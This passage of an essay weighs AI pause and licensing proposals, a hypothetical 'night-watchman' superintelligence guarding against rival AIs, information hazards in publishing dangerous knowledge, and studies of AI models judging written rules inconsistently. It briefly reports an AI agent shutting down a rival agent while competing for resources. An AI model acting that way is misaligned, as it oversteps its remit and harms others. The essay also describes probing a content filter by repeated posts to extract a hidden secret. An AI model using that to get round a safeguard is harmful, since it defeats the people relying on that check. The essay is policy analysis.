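Amodei opposes a general pause. His November plan would require companies to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before release. Government-approved testers would examine it, and the authorities could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day version of this wait on itself and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

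Some politicians consider this far too mild. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

| Proposal | What the law would stop | What would lift the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
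| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Solving the safety problems, perhaps after decades |
| *AI 2040* | Secret racing to superintelligence | Gradual, verified progress until 2040 |
| Amodei | Models that fail safety standards | Meeting the standards |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligent AI | Nothing |

The permanent ban is the hardest of these to defend as protection against aggression. The bill would forbid building a superintelligence even if everyone on Earth agreed to the risk, in which case building it would violate nobody's rights. Amodei's plan would let people build AI under licence and inspection, much as existing law lets them fly airliners. This is easier to reconcile with people's freedom, but a licensing authority goes well beyond the role of a night-watchman state.

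The proposals also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Under the draft treaty, nobody may build until people know how to do it safely. By contrast, a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to clear before it could block a company's AI, according to Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints Mowshowitz sets out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. While the odds remain this uncertain, hardly anyone can prove that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will usually lose.

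### The guardian's ban on rivals

Many opponents of these laws think the laws are meant to keep the leading companies ahead. The Blaze argues that big firms can absorb the cost of rules more easily than newcomers. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. A guardian that blocked rival AIs would invite the same suspicion.

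Nozick met a similar problem when he asked why a protection agency may stop people who enforce their own rights. Suppose a man decides by drawing cards that his neighbour stole his bicycle, and sets out to take hers in return. She may be the thief, but he has no good reason to think so. Nozick held that nobody may punish a person without finding out by a reliable method that she is guilty, so she may resist, and her agency may resist on her behalf. Anyone is entitled to stop punishment based on an unreliable method, but only the strongest agency can stop everyone who uses one. It therefore ends up with something like a monopoly without claiming a special right to one.

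The guardian could defend its ban in the same terms. Anyone may protect other people from a machine that nobody has shown to be safe, and only the guardian is strong enough to do it every time. Defence of others is a good argument for stopping a company that is about to switch on a superintelligence it doesn't understand.

But it doesn't justify the whole ban. Nozick's agency allows people to use a method it knows to be reliable. The guardian in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would prevent comparably powerful AIs "that aren't aligned to it". Forethought would likewise require new superintelligences to be aligned to its nightwatchman or unable to interfere with it. These rules test for loyalty or weakness, so a superintelligence built by Brazil would fail if it answered to Brazilians, even if it were perfectly safe for people.

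The guardian's builders would also have done what the guardian later forbids. Neyman wants the major powers to be able to check the guardian for hidden back doors. If passing such checks is enough to make the guardian acceptable, it should be enough for a rival too.

The guardian still has an honest reason to block the rival. Two AIs that are each safe alone might come into conflict, and the guardian can't promise to stop an invasion if the invader has an AI that can defeat it. But the guardian is then defending its own supremacy because of what might happen without it, and any government could use the same argument against an opposition party with an army of supporters.

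The guardian's motives would be harder to trust if it also ran a business. Neyman thinks it might be reasonable to let the guardian earn money in the world economy to pay for its own improvement, but it would then be competing with AIs whose capabilities it limits. A guardian trained only to keep the peace might not care about profits, but present models give some reason for caution. ITmedia describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. Anthropic's Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent, though it had not been instructed to act as a guardian.

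A monopoly is also dangerous if the monopolist is faulty. Forethought concedes that if every nightwatchman had the same bug, all the settled star systems would be in trouble at once, and suggests giving them different designs. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every nightwatchman fails together. With ten, they will almost certainly never all fail, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6 per cent. Using ten designs is therefore safer than using one if the worst a flawed nightwatchman can do is oppress its own star system, but more dangerous if a single failure could destroy the universe.

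Neyman suggests that if the United States and China couldn't trust a single guardian for Earth, they could each build one. The Chinese guardian might oversee America and its allies, and the American guardian everyone else. Neither would have a monopoly, and each would have a capable critic. Neyman leaves open what would happen if the American guardian moved to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese guardian moved to stop the American one.

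## Publishing dangerous knowledge

A virologist who keeps a deadly strain of flu in a locked freezer can still endanger everyone by publishing how she made it. If every word of her paper is true and she gives it away free, she has not touched, robbed or deceived anyone, yet one reader might use it to kill millions of people. A guardian that exists to prevent mass murder would have a strong reason to stop her, but one that polices only force and fraud seems to have none.

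The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard. An idea hazard can arise without such detail. For example, learning that nuclear fission could power a bomb might be enough to start a capable physicist working on one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. An expert who lists the most harmful methods of attack out of concern helps an attacker choose among the many available.

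Bostrom's list covers ways that knowledge can hurt people, whether or not anyone has wronged them. It includes film spoilers and a job applicant who loses to a better-informed rival. A guardian shouldn't protect the applicant from that rival, so it needs a further test for which hazards it may use force against. The choice of test is especially serious under a side constraint against aggression, because if publishing the paper isn't aggression, then seizing the virologist's computer to stop her is.

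### Whether the reader's choice clears the writer

In *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard considers a man who tells two others to go and riot. He argues that calling this a crime assumes they couldn't help obeying. In a 1960s column collected in the Mises Institute's *Never a Dull Moment*, he put it more strongly, holding that anyone who acts on such advice is "solely responsible" for what he does. By this reasoning, someone who reads a paper about a virus and then releases it is the only aggressor, because he could have read the paper and done nothing.

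Under this rule, the guardian would never have to predict what readers will do with a chemistry textbook, and no author would be responsible for what a reader did with her book.

Rothbard made one exception, for a gang boss who orders his men to rob a bank. The boss shares their guilt as an accessory, someone who takes part in a crime without committing it himself. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *EconLog Book Club*, thinks this exception destroys the rule. Rothbard regarded the state as a criminal gang, and most political leaders never personally hurt anyone. If giving orders weren't a crime, Hitler would have been a mere "cheerleader" for the Holocaust. But if giving orders is a crime, Caplan can't see why urging a crowd to riot isn't, since the crowd and the henchmen are equally free to refuse.

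Other libertarians also disagree with Rothbard about incitement. Kinsella and Tinsley reject his position in *Causation and Aggression* (2004), though Mortellaro defends it against them in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009). Kinsella and Tinsley define aggression as action that intentionally violates, or threatens to violate, someone's body or property without consent. On that definition, an author looks like an aggressor if he publishes in order to get people killed, but not if he publishes to get a vaccine made. Nozick objected to the idea behind "solely responsible". He thought responsibility isn't a fixed amount that one person can use up, so the man who incites a rioter can be guilty even though the rioter is fully guilty.

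Rothbard's argument is even weaker for instructions. He argues that words can't make a free person want to burn a shop in a riot, but instructions can enable harm without changing what anyone wants. A man may have wanted to poison his city for years and learned how only when he read the paper. His free choice makes him guilty, but the author still made him able to do it, much as the arms dealer equips a customer who decides for himself how to use the weapons.

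### Accomplices and reckless authors

Ordinary criminal law can hold the author liable as an accomplice if she meant to help a criminal or knew she was helping one. It can also hold her liable for recklessness if she knew that publishing carried a serious and unjustified risk and did it anyway.

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh shows how much ordinary writing a ban on dangerous knowledge would threaten. Textbooks explain explosives, thrillers describe murders realistically, computer scientists publish flaws in popular software, and newspapers name witnesses whom criminals might then find. Most of this writing has lawful uses too. Publishing a software flaw helps criminals, but it also helps people fix the flaw or decide whether to buy the software. Volokh printed the web addresses of some of his examples, reasoning that criminals could find them with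 a quick search anyway.

American law focuses on what the author intended or knew. It forbids people from spreading bomb-making information intending that someone use it to commit a crime, or from giving it to someone they know plans to do so. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a manual for contract killers could be liable for murders the manual had facilitated. The manual remained available after the ruling, and a web search turned up about eight copies, according to notes of a talk in the Berkman Center's *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech*.

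Intent is hard for a court to prove, and Volokh warns against guessing at it. A guardian might judge it better, but intent is the wrong test for preventing a massacre, because the same instructions are just as deadly whatever the poster intends. Volokh would protect most speech that helps criminals, with exceptions for information that can do extraordinarily serious harm and information with virtually no lawful use. He recognises that it is hard to say where extraordinary harm begins. A guardian could ask judges to work that out case by case, but it would still have to decide before publication whether the threshold is 50 likely deaths or 50,000.

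Three disclosures about an imaginary virus bring out the differences.

| Disclosure | Rothbard's free choice | Complicity | Recklessness | Volokh's exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biologist emails full instructions to a man who has told her he wants to kill his whole city | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A biologist posts the same instructions for everyone, hoping to frighten governments into paying for a vaccine | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
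| A columnist writes, with no details, that such a virus is possible and that laboratories need more inspections | Allowed | Allowed | Usually allowed | Allowed |

The email should be an easy case, and Rothbard's view doesn't clearly forbid it, which counts against the view. Someone who knowingly gives a killer the means to kill is normally liable as an accessory, but on his view the killer is solely responsible.

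The public post is a harder case. Suppose three million people read it, one in a million of them would like to use it for an attack, and each of those has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of an attack is then about 3 per cent. If an attack would kill ten million people, the post causes 300,000 expected deaths, even though its author wishes everybody well and almost every reader is harmless. But to call her reckless, the guardian must also estimate how many people the vaccine would save and how much sooner the post would produce it. It must again weigh the good an act does against the risk, as it had to under McCarthy's theory.

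The column creates an idea hazard and an attention hazard, but people in a free society can hardly demand laboratory inspections if nobody may say why they are needed. If the columnist secretly hoped that a reader would try to make the virus, the complicity test might forbid the column, even though his hope would not make it more dangerous. I doubt many people would accept a guardian that deleted one of two identical columns because of what its author hoped.

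### A bomb, a flu and two kinds of broken code

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* was about to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland thought secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons, and he had put the article together from public sources and interviews. But American law treats data on nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning classified as soon as anyone thinks of it, even a journalist with no access to official files. A federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish. Six months later a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article, which nobody is known to have used to build a bomb.

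The bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012 began when two research teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Many scientists replied that health officials needed those details to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, and nobody had a working system for sending them only to the people who needed them. In March 2012, after the teams had revised their papers, the board dropped its request, approving one paper unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. The journals published both.

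Late in 2026, AI companies had to decide what to do with discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. An unreleased Anthropic model found a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand such computers. Anthropic showed the results to several outside experts on 16 November and published them two weeks later. On the same day, a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations even against the weakest versions of the current American standards. It expected other researchers to improve the attack and advised everyone to keep switching to the new standards.

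People who read about the attack could therefore learn at once that it didn't threaten them. The two weeks before publication went less well. Word had got out after a workshop at MIT, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle".

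Other discoveries remain secret. On 2 December America's National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and didn't name the affected systems. Ollie Whitehouse, a British official, confirmed a new and valid discovery, separate from Anthropic's published work. He declined to say which systems it affected and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

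It makes sense to treat the two discoveries differently. An attack that no conceivable computer could carry out is safe to publish, and publication lets people test the methods they will depend on. As the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR, people with the best AI models should be trying to break cryptography, because nothing else would make us trust it. Publishing a flaw in systems that people use today might help thieves before anyone could fix it. But outsiders have to trust that the secret discovery is such a flaw.

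### The unilateralist's curse

Secrecy also depends on everyone who knows the secret. If 20 laboratories have worked out how to make a dangerous virus and 19 of them decide that publishing would be too risky, the twentieth can still publish the method.

Bostrom, with the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone on behalf of everybody, someone is likely to act too readily, even if all the members mean well. Each laboratory must guess whether publication would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the benefits and others will underestimate them, and the laboratory that overestimates them most will be the one that publishes.

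If each of 20 holders has an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64 per cent.

In practice the holders' decisions are partly correlated, because they read the same journals and talk to each other. If they always reached the same decision, the chance of publication would be only 5 per cent. One remedy is to make them agree to follow the majority. With 20 independent holders, the chance that 11 or more favour publishing is less than one in a billion.

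Vetoes have the same problem in reverse. If 20 reviewers must all approve a harmless and useful paper, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it 64 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimous approval therefore lets the most nervous reviewer block many good papers.

AI will probably increase the number of laboratories that hold the same dangerous knowledge, since two models that are equally good at mathematics may find the same flaw in the same month. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA spoke of AI companies in the plural. A guardian could end the unilateralist's curse by stopping the one laboratory that would publish when the others would not. But it would then be deciding alone for everyone, and if it wrongly suppressed a paper, no bolder laboratory could correct the mistake.

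### Forbid, delay, or watch the laboratories

A guardian that simply forbade dangerous publications would have to read drafts, private messages and laboratory notebooks, and probably listen to conversations. Even if it deleted the paper, the virologist would remember what she had written. Bostrom calls the danger of becoming a target because of what one knows a "knowing-too-much hazard", and she would face it for the rest of her life. If dangerous ideas were "born secret", meaning classified from the moment someone thought of them, anyone who worked out the same thing independently would face it too.

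The best case for a ban comes from the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. He worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover some if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up. Society might build defences against most such recipes, but the worst would be extremely difficult to defend against. If there were an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, for example, the only protection would be to suppress the research that led to it. A guardian that insisted on free speech even then would be protecting the publication of instructions that could kill everyone.

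Delaying publication is milder and often works. Nielsen notes that how dangerous a recipe is depends on its surroundings, since a virus that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune. It therefore matters whether the vaccine or the recipe comes first. Computer security already follows this principle. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that an AI scan found a bug in Bitcoin's software in October 2026, and that the developers fixed it before telling the public. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic coordinated disclosure with the designers of HAWK, an experimental signature scheme, before announcing in July that its AI had weakened the scheme.

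Replacing the world's cryptography takes years, whereas fixing a bug takes weeks. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says the American government's timetable has agencies moving their most important systems to post-quantum standards by the end of 2030 or 2031 and the rest by 2035. If a guardian kept a flaw secret for nine years, and outsiders had a 20 per cent chance of rediscovering it each year, the probability that they would find it in that time would be 1 − 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 87 per cent. Waiting also does not protect messages that spies have already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later.

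Making an author wait to publish is still force, though she loses much less than she would under a permanent ban. If the guardian followed Nozick's principle of compensation, it would pay her for any disadvantage the delay caused, such as missing out on a job because she had no publications.

The third option is to police materials and acts but leave people free to write what they like. This suits a night-watchman state best, because the guardian can watch uranium plants and virus laboratories and ignore libraries. The need for materials also explains why Morland's article did so little damage. The fuel for a nuclear bomb is very hard to make or buy, so an enthusiast with a perfect diagram still can't build one.

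If the guardian waits to stop the act instead of the publication, its success depends on what an attacker needs besides the knowledge. Making a virus requires a laboratory and supplies, and the guardian can inspect both. Exploiting a flaw in cryptography may require only a laptop, so the guardian would have to watch every laptop, which is almost as intrusive as reading everyone's mail. Published instructions would also lead more people to attempt attacks, so, as with shots fired into crowds, more people would die from the guardian's rare mistakes.

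A sensible guardian might therefore leave speech free wherever it can control the materials, delay publication where a fix is coming, and ban only recipes that no defence could stop. It could justify the delays and bans as defence of others only if publishing counts as endangering them. Sending the email in the table plainly counts. The well-meant public post also counts if imposing a risk can be aggression, but the guardian would then be using force against someone who only told the truth.

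### Rules with secret reasons

A rule has to describe what it forbids. Police can explain a speed limit without weakening it, but they can't fully explain a ban on publishing a particular way to make a virus without publishing the method themselves.

Even a vague ban reveals something. Bostrom remarks that an adversary who notices someone concealing an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The American government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* showed every reader that an amateur had got important things right. The secret of 2026 has leaked a little in the same way. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said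 he had been briefed on something but couldn't give details. Gongora's *Digital security* quotes his answer when asked what was affected: "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." That may have been a hint or just cautious advice, but code-breakers now have a reason to look there first.

A perfectly accurate guardian would reveal the knowledge it was trying to hide. Suppose that one of a million possible designs for a weapon works, and that the guardian blocks a document if and only if it contains the working design. Someone who knows nothing about weapons could try to post half a million of the designs in one document. If the guardian blocks the post, the working design is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other. He then splits the right half again and repeats the test. Twenty posts are enough to find the weapon, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a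 million. The guardian could stop this by punishing the attempts or by blocking many harmless designs as well. A ban that keeps its secret must therefore cover a lot of harmless writing, and the guardian can't tell the people who wrote it that it blocked their work only to hide the dangerous design.

People also can't contest a decision if they aren't allowed to know the reasons for it. In the *Progressive* case, the government filed some of its arguments in secret, and the magazine's lawyers, who had clearance to read them, couldn't discuss them with the editors. Elected politicians may not be much better informed. MeriTalk reports that hours before Anthropic published its four papers, two members of Congress were still asking a committee chairman to arrange a classified briefing about whether AI could break encryption.

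Nielsen describes how secrecy also weakens public argument. Sceptics reasonably want a detailed account of how a catastrophe could happen, but people who think they can see a way are reluctant to describe it, in case they help bring it about. So the more responsible they are, the less convincing they sound. A guardian that had found a recipe for ruin would have the same problem. If it announced that it was blocking a branch of chemistry to save everyone's lives, the public couldn't tell from the announcement whether it was lying.

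Outside reviewers reduce the problem but don't remove it. Readers could trust the published assessment of Anthropic's attack partly because known cryptographers wrote it and anyone could check their claims against the papers. CIRG also asks AI companies to reveal which systems they failed to break and how hard they tried, because people need that information to choose a system. One of its members, Chris Peikert, warns in Coin Insider that uncertainty "does real damage", because it can drive people away from sound methods. If a discovery were kept secret, a panel could say only that it had checked the finding and agreed with it. That would help if the reviewers were independent, but the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it may be using a flaw that it keeps secret.

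A guardian would have a similar conflict of interest over its own weaknesses. Suppose an engineer discovers that a certain radio signal blinds it for an hour. Publishing this would be an extremely serious information hazard, because every would-be murderer would know when to strike. Yet if the guardian had begun to abuse its power, the discovery might be people's only way to stop it, and the rule against publishing dangerous knowledge would keep them from learning about it.

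## Who decides the unclear cases

If the guardian rules on whether an engineer may publish the signal that blinds it, it is judging its own case. It has less at stake in most other disputes, but it can't leave any of them undecided. When its rule doesn't make clear whether wood smoke or a true statement counts as aggression, the guardian must still either step in or stand by, and people learn from its choice what they may do to each other. In those cases, it makes the law as well as enforcing it, unless somebody else decides what the law is.

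### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why rules leave some cases unsettled, a problem he called open texture. In his terms, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) quotes, a rule in general language has a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt". A ban on vehicles in the park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, toy cars or the tank on a war memorial.

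Hart traced open texture to two human limits. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. A council that bans vehicles from a park wants quiet and is thinking of cars. It hasn't considered how much quiet it would give up to let a child drive an electric toy car there. When a child arrives in one, an official has to make that choice, and Hart thought this was close to legislating.

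A superintelligence would know most of the relevant facts, such as how loud the toy car was and which visitors minded. But it couldn't find out what the council had decided about toy cars, because the council hadn't decided anything. People who write a rule against force are likewise thinking of stabbings, and may have no settled view about a simulated mind on a private computer.

Adding instructions on how to read the rule helps only a little. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes Hart's remark that canons of interpretation, the maxims judges use to read statutes, "cannot, any more than other rules, provide for their own interpretation."

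Hart held that judges can get the law wrong even when their rulings are final. In a game of "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer announces, so he can't miscount. In an ordinary game with an official scorer, his ruling is final, but the players can still complain that he miscounted. Similarly, a guardian that let a stabbing go ahead would have misapplied the rule against force. If it ruled on whether smoke counts as force, people could dislike the ruling, but they would find it much harder to show that it was wrong.

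The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that judges do not make law, even in hard cases. He imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman skill and patience, who finds the right answer by working out which principles best fit and justify his community's past law. A superintelligence could come close to being Hercules, but he works from one community's constitution, statutes and precedents. A guardian for all of humanity would have a short rule and some two hundred legal systems with different interpretations of it. It would have to choose whose past law its principles should fit before it could reason like Hercules.

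### How present AI systems read unclear rules

AI companies already use AI models to judge whether other models obey a written list of principles, so researchers can measure how often such a list settles a case. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its model Claude and asked five AI models whether real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

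In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two good values against each other, such as a board presentation that must sound certain but also be honest. They gave the requests to twelve leading models, whose answers diverged widely in more than 70,000 cases. Three models then judged 5,000 answers against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its AIs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

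Zhang and colleagues found that most of these disagreements came from reading the principles differently, not from carelessness. In one case, a parent had asked an OpenAI model for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model had written one. One judge model passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while another failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. A guardian policing fraud would likewise have to decide whether a seller's half-truth counts as fraud.

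A single model's verdicts can also contradict each other. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on each rule separately, then on the whole list at once. A model might mark an answer as breaking one rule, then mark it as breaking none of the rules on a list that included that one. These contradictions became more common as the list grew.

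| Study | Who applied the rules | Rules | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Five AI models | 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles | For 20 rules, at least one dissent in more than half of conversations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three AI models | OpenAI's Model Spec | Each pair differed on 23 to 32 per cent of answers |
| Liao and colleagues | Six AI models, each compared with itself | Two rules from a simplified Model Spec | Contradictions in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations |
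| Liao and colleagues | The same six models | All 57 rules | Contradictions in 40 to 80 per cent |

The last two rows support a minimal mandate, since a guardian with two rules should contradict itself less than one with 57. However, "no force" and "no fraud" are short only because they leave out the definitions, and defining them fully would produce a long list again. Liao and colleagues also found that the models nearly always became more lenient when they read a rule as part of a list. All six became less likely to find a breach of the rule against pursuing goals nobody had given the AI, the rule a guardian with a narrow job would most need to keep.

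Redrafting can make a rule clearer, but it may also change what the rule requires. One of He and colleagues' rules required an AI to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. An automated process rewrote it as a rule not to "promote or condone" them. Disagreement between different ways of reading the rule fell by about 90 per cent, and most of the seven people who checked the new wording saw no substantial change in meaning. That may be right for a chatbot, but the old rule would require a guardian to stop torturers, while the new one would only require it not to help or approve of them.

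A model's answer may also fail to show how doubtful a case is. When an American judge asked ChatGPT whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping", it answered yes without qualification, but *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that other prompts produced the opposite answer. A human judge would normally set out the competing definitions and explain the choice between them.

A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than any of these models and could probably give the same answer every time, which would make its rulings predictable. But that consistency wouldn't show that the rulings followed from the rule, because a guardian that always counted smoke as force would be just as consistent as one that never did.

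### Kant's objection to a wise enforcer

Immanuel Kant would have had concerns about even a perfectly consistent and well-meaning guardian. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that without a public authority, people's rights to land and goods are only provisional. They may defend what they hold, but nothing yet conclusively settles what belongs to them.

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in *Force and Freedom* (2009), stresses that Kant's argument doesn't depend on people being selfish or biased. Two honest neighbours can read an old deed differently, and without a court each is entitled to act on their own reading. If the stronger neighbour builds a fence where he sincerely thinks the boundary runs, the weaker neighbour's land now ends where he says it does. Ripstein's Kant thinks everyone has a right to be independent, meaning not subject to another person's choice, and she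 has lost some of that independence even if his reading is a good one. Claiming unowned land raises the same problem, because the claim obliges everyone else to keep off, and one person can't impose such a duty alone.

Kant's solution is a state with a legislature, an executive and courts. A judge who settles a boundary dispute between neighbours acts for the public, under laws made in everyone's name, so neither neighbour has to submit to the other's private judgment. A guardian that nobody has authorised is still in the position of the stronger neighbour, because it sets the boundary by its own judgment, even if it wants no land for itself.

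A superintelligence's wisdom gives it a good claim to decide whether an act counts as force or fraud when there is a right answer that a human magistrate might miss. Most people would then rather have the superintelligence get it right than a tired magistrate get it wrong. When the act really is unclear, there is no right answer to find, so the superintelligence's wisdom gives it less of a claim to decide.

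Kant's argument is also awkward for his defenders, because most states began in conquest and most people never authorised the judges who rule on their property. Kant even thought people could rightly force each other to leave the state of nature and live under common laws, and a guardian's builders could claim to be doing that. But they would then owe humanity a legislature as well as an enforcer. Rand's robot met that requirement, since it enforced laws that people had made.

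### Custom, courts and contract

Many libertarians think courts and custom can settle the details without a legislature. Friedrich Hayek argued in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973) that judges can discover rules by deciding one dispute at a time, guided by what people already expect of each other. Much of English common law grew this way. Medieval merchants had their own courts, and other traders might refuse to deal with anyone who ignored a ruling. Under Bramwell's rule for neighbours, how much bonfire smoke is too much also depends on local custom.

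This partly answers Kant. If both neighbours choose an arbitrator, the weaker one isn't submitting to the stronger one's opinion.

Contracts would be least affected by having a single enforcer, because two traders could name an arbitrator and the guardian would only have to enforce the decision. But in most of the hard cases, the people involved have no contract. The Sunday driver never agreed on an arbitrator with Jones, and the virologist can't sign an agreement with everyone her paper might endanger.

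Local courts would lose more, because their authority depended partly on there being other courts. A merchant who distrusted the court at one fair could trade at another. A bad precedent in one country also did limited damage, since judges elsewhere could see the results and rule differently. A guardian could preserve some of this variety by enforcing French rules in France and German rules in Germany. But if French courts counted wood smoke as aggression and German courts didn't, the guardian would have to pick one reading for both countries when smoke drifted from Germany into France.

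Custom would also be hard to change, because perfect enforcement would stop the first people to depart from it. The libertarian reply therefore works fairly well for traders and for neighbours with settled habits. It doesn't work for disputes between strangers or for new kinds of case, and advanced technology would produce a lot of both.

### Panels, real and simulated

Proposals for guardians include several ways to settle unclear cases. One case to test them on is a government shooting forty protesters, which falls between a single murder and a genocide.

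The designers could tell the guardian to stay out whenever the rule is unclear. American courts do something similar when they strike down criminal laws too vague for ordinary people to follow. But the guardian would have to decide which cases were unclear, and if it stayed out of this one, the soldiers would fire.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* compares deciding unclear cases to interpreting statutes, and suggests giving the job to a court-like group of people, AIs, or people with AI assistance. Neyman leaves open who would appoint the group's members, and whoever did would gain enormous power. Ordinary judges rely on a government to carry out their rulings, but these judges would command an ASI stronger than every army. Bribing or kidnapping five members of a nine-person panel could therefore be worth more than winning a war.

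A human panel would also be slow. The guardian might see the soldiers loading their rifles an hour before they fired, while the panel would need days to hear both sides. If the guardian had to wait, governments would learn to act before the panel could rule. But if it could stop the soldiers first and ask the panel later, it would be acting on its own interpretation in every emergency.

A commenter on Neyman's post doubted that an AI would be a much better judge than people, and noted that powerful countries have rarely deferred to impartial judges even when they could have found them. Neyman also suggests dividing the guardian's work between separate systems, with one choosing an action, another checking that it falls within the mandate, and a third carrying it out. This should catch some blunders, but if the first two systems interpreted the mandate differently, somebody would have to decide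 between them.

Neyman's faster alternative is for the guardian to simulate a particular panel and do whatever its members would agree on. That gives power to the people who choose the members, and to whoever decides what the simulated members hear and in what order. If the panel votes to stop the soldiers in 60 per cent of runs and to hold back in the rest, the decision also depends on whether the guardian uses the first run or the most common result. Simulated panellists can't resign or complain to a newspaper, as real ones can. If the simulation were detailed enough to be conscious, the guardian would also have to decide whether it was acceptable to switch the panel off after the ruling.

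Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested a much simpler kind of simulated panel. They wrote 20 university policies on speech and asked Americans how each would apply to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty people, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the average share of judgments that a policy permits something. The score is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.64 when the split is 80 to 20, and 1 when it is even. AI models then played invented characters, such as an administrator and a student activist, and answered the same questions.

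The policies that divided the simulated people tended to divide the real ones too, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.48. A superintelligence would presumably simulate people much more accurately. Dong and colleagues also warn that simulated raters could lend a "veneer of stakeholder consultation" to decisions made without consulting the people affected, and better simulation wouldn't solve that problem. On Kant's view, a guardian that correctly predicted what a panel would have authorised would still lack anyone's authorisation.

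### Bargains and votes

Neyman's third idea is for the guardian to settle unclear cases by working out a fair bargain between the world's powers, weighted by how much power each has. He adds that the rule would need to be specified better. It would favour countries that are already strong. Niger has about 1/300 of the world's people but produces roughly 1/5,000 of world output, so if output measured power, its farmers would have almost no say in whether carbon emissions count as aggression. A powerful government that shot protesters could bargain for a narrow definition of genocide, and the protesters would have no part in the bargain.

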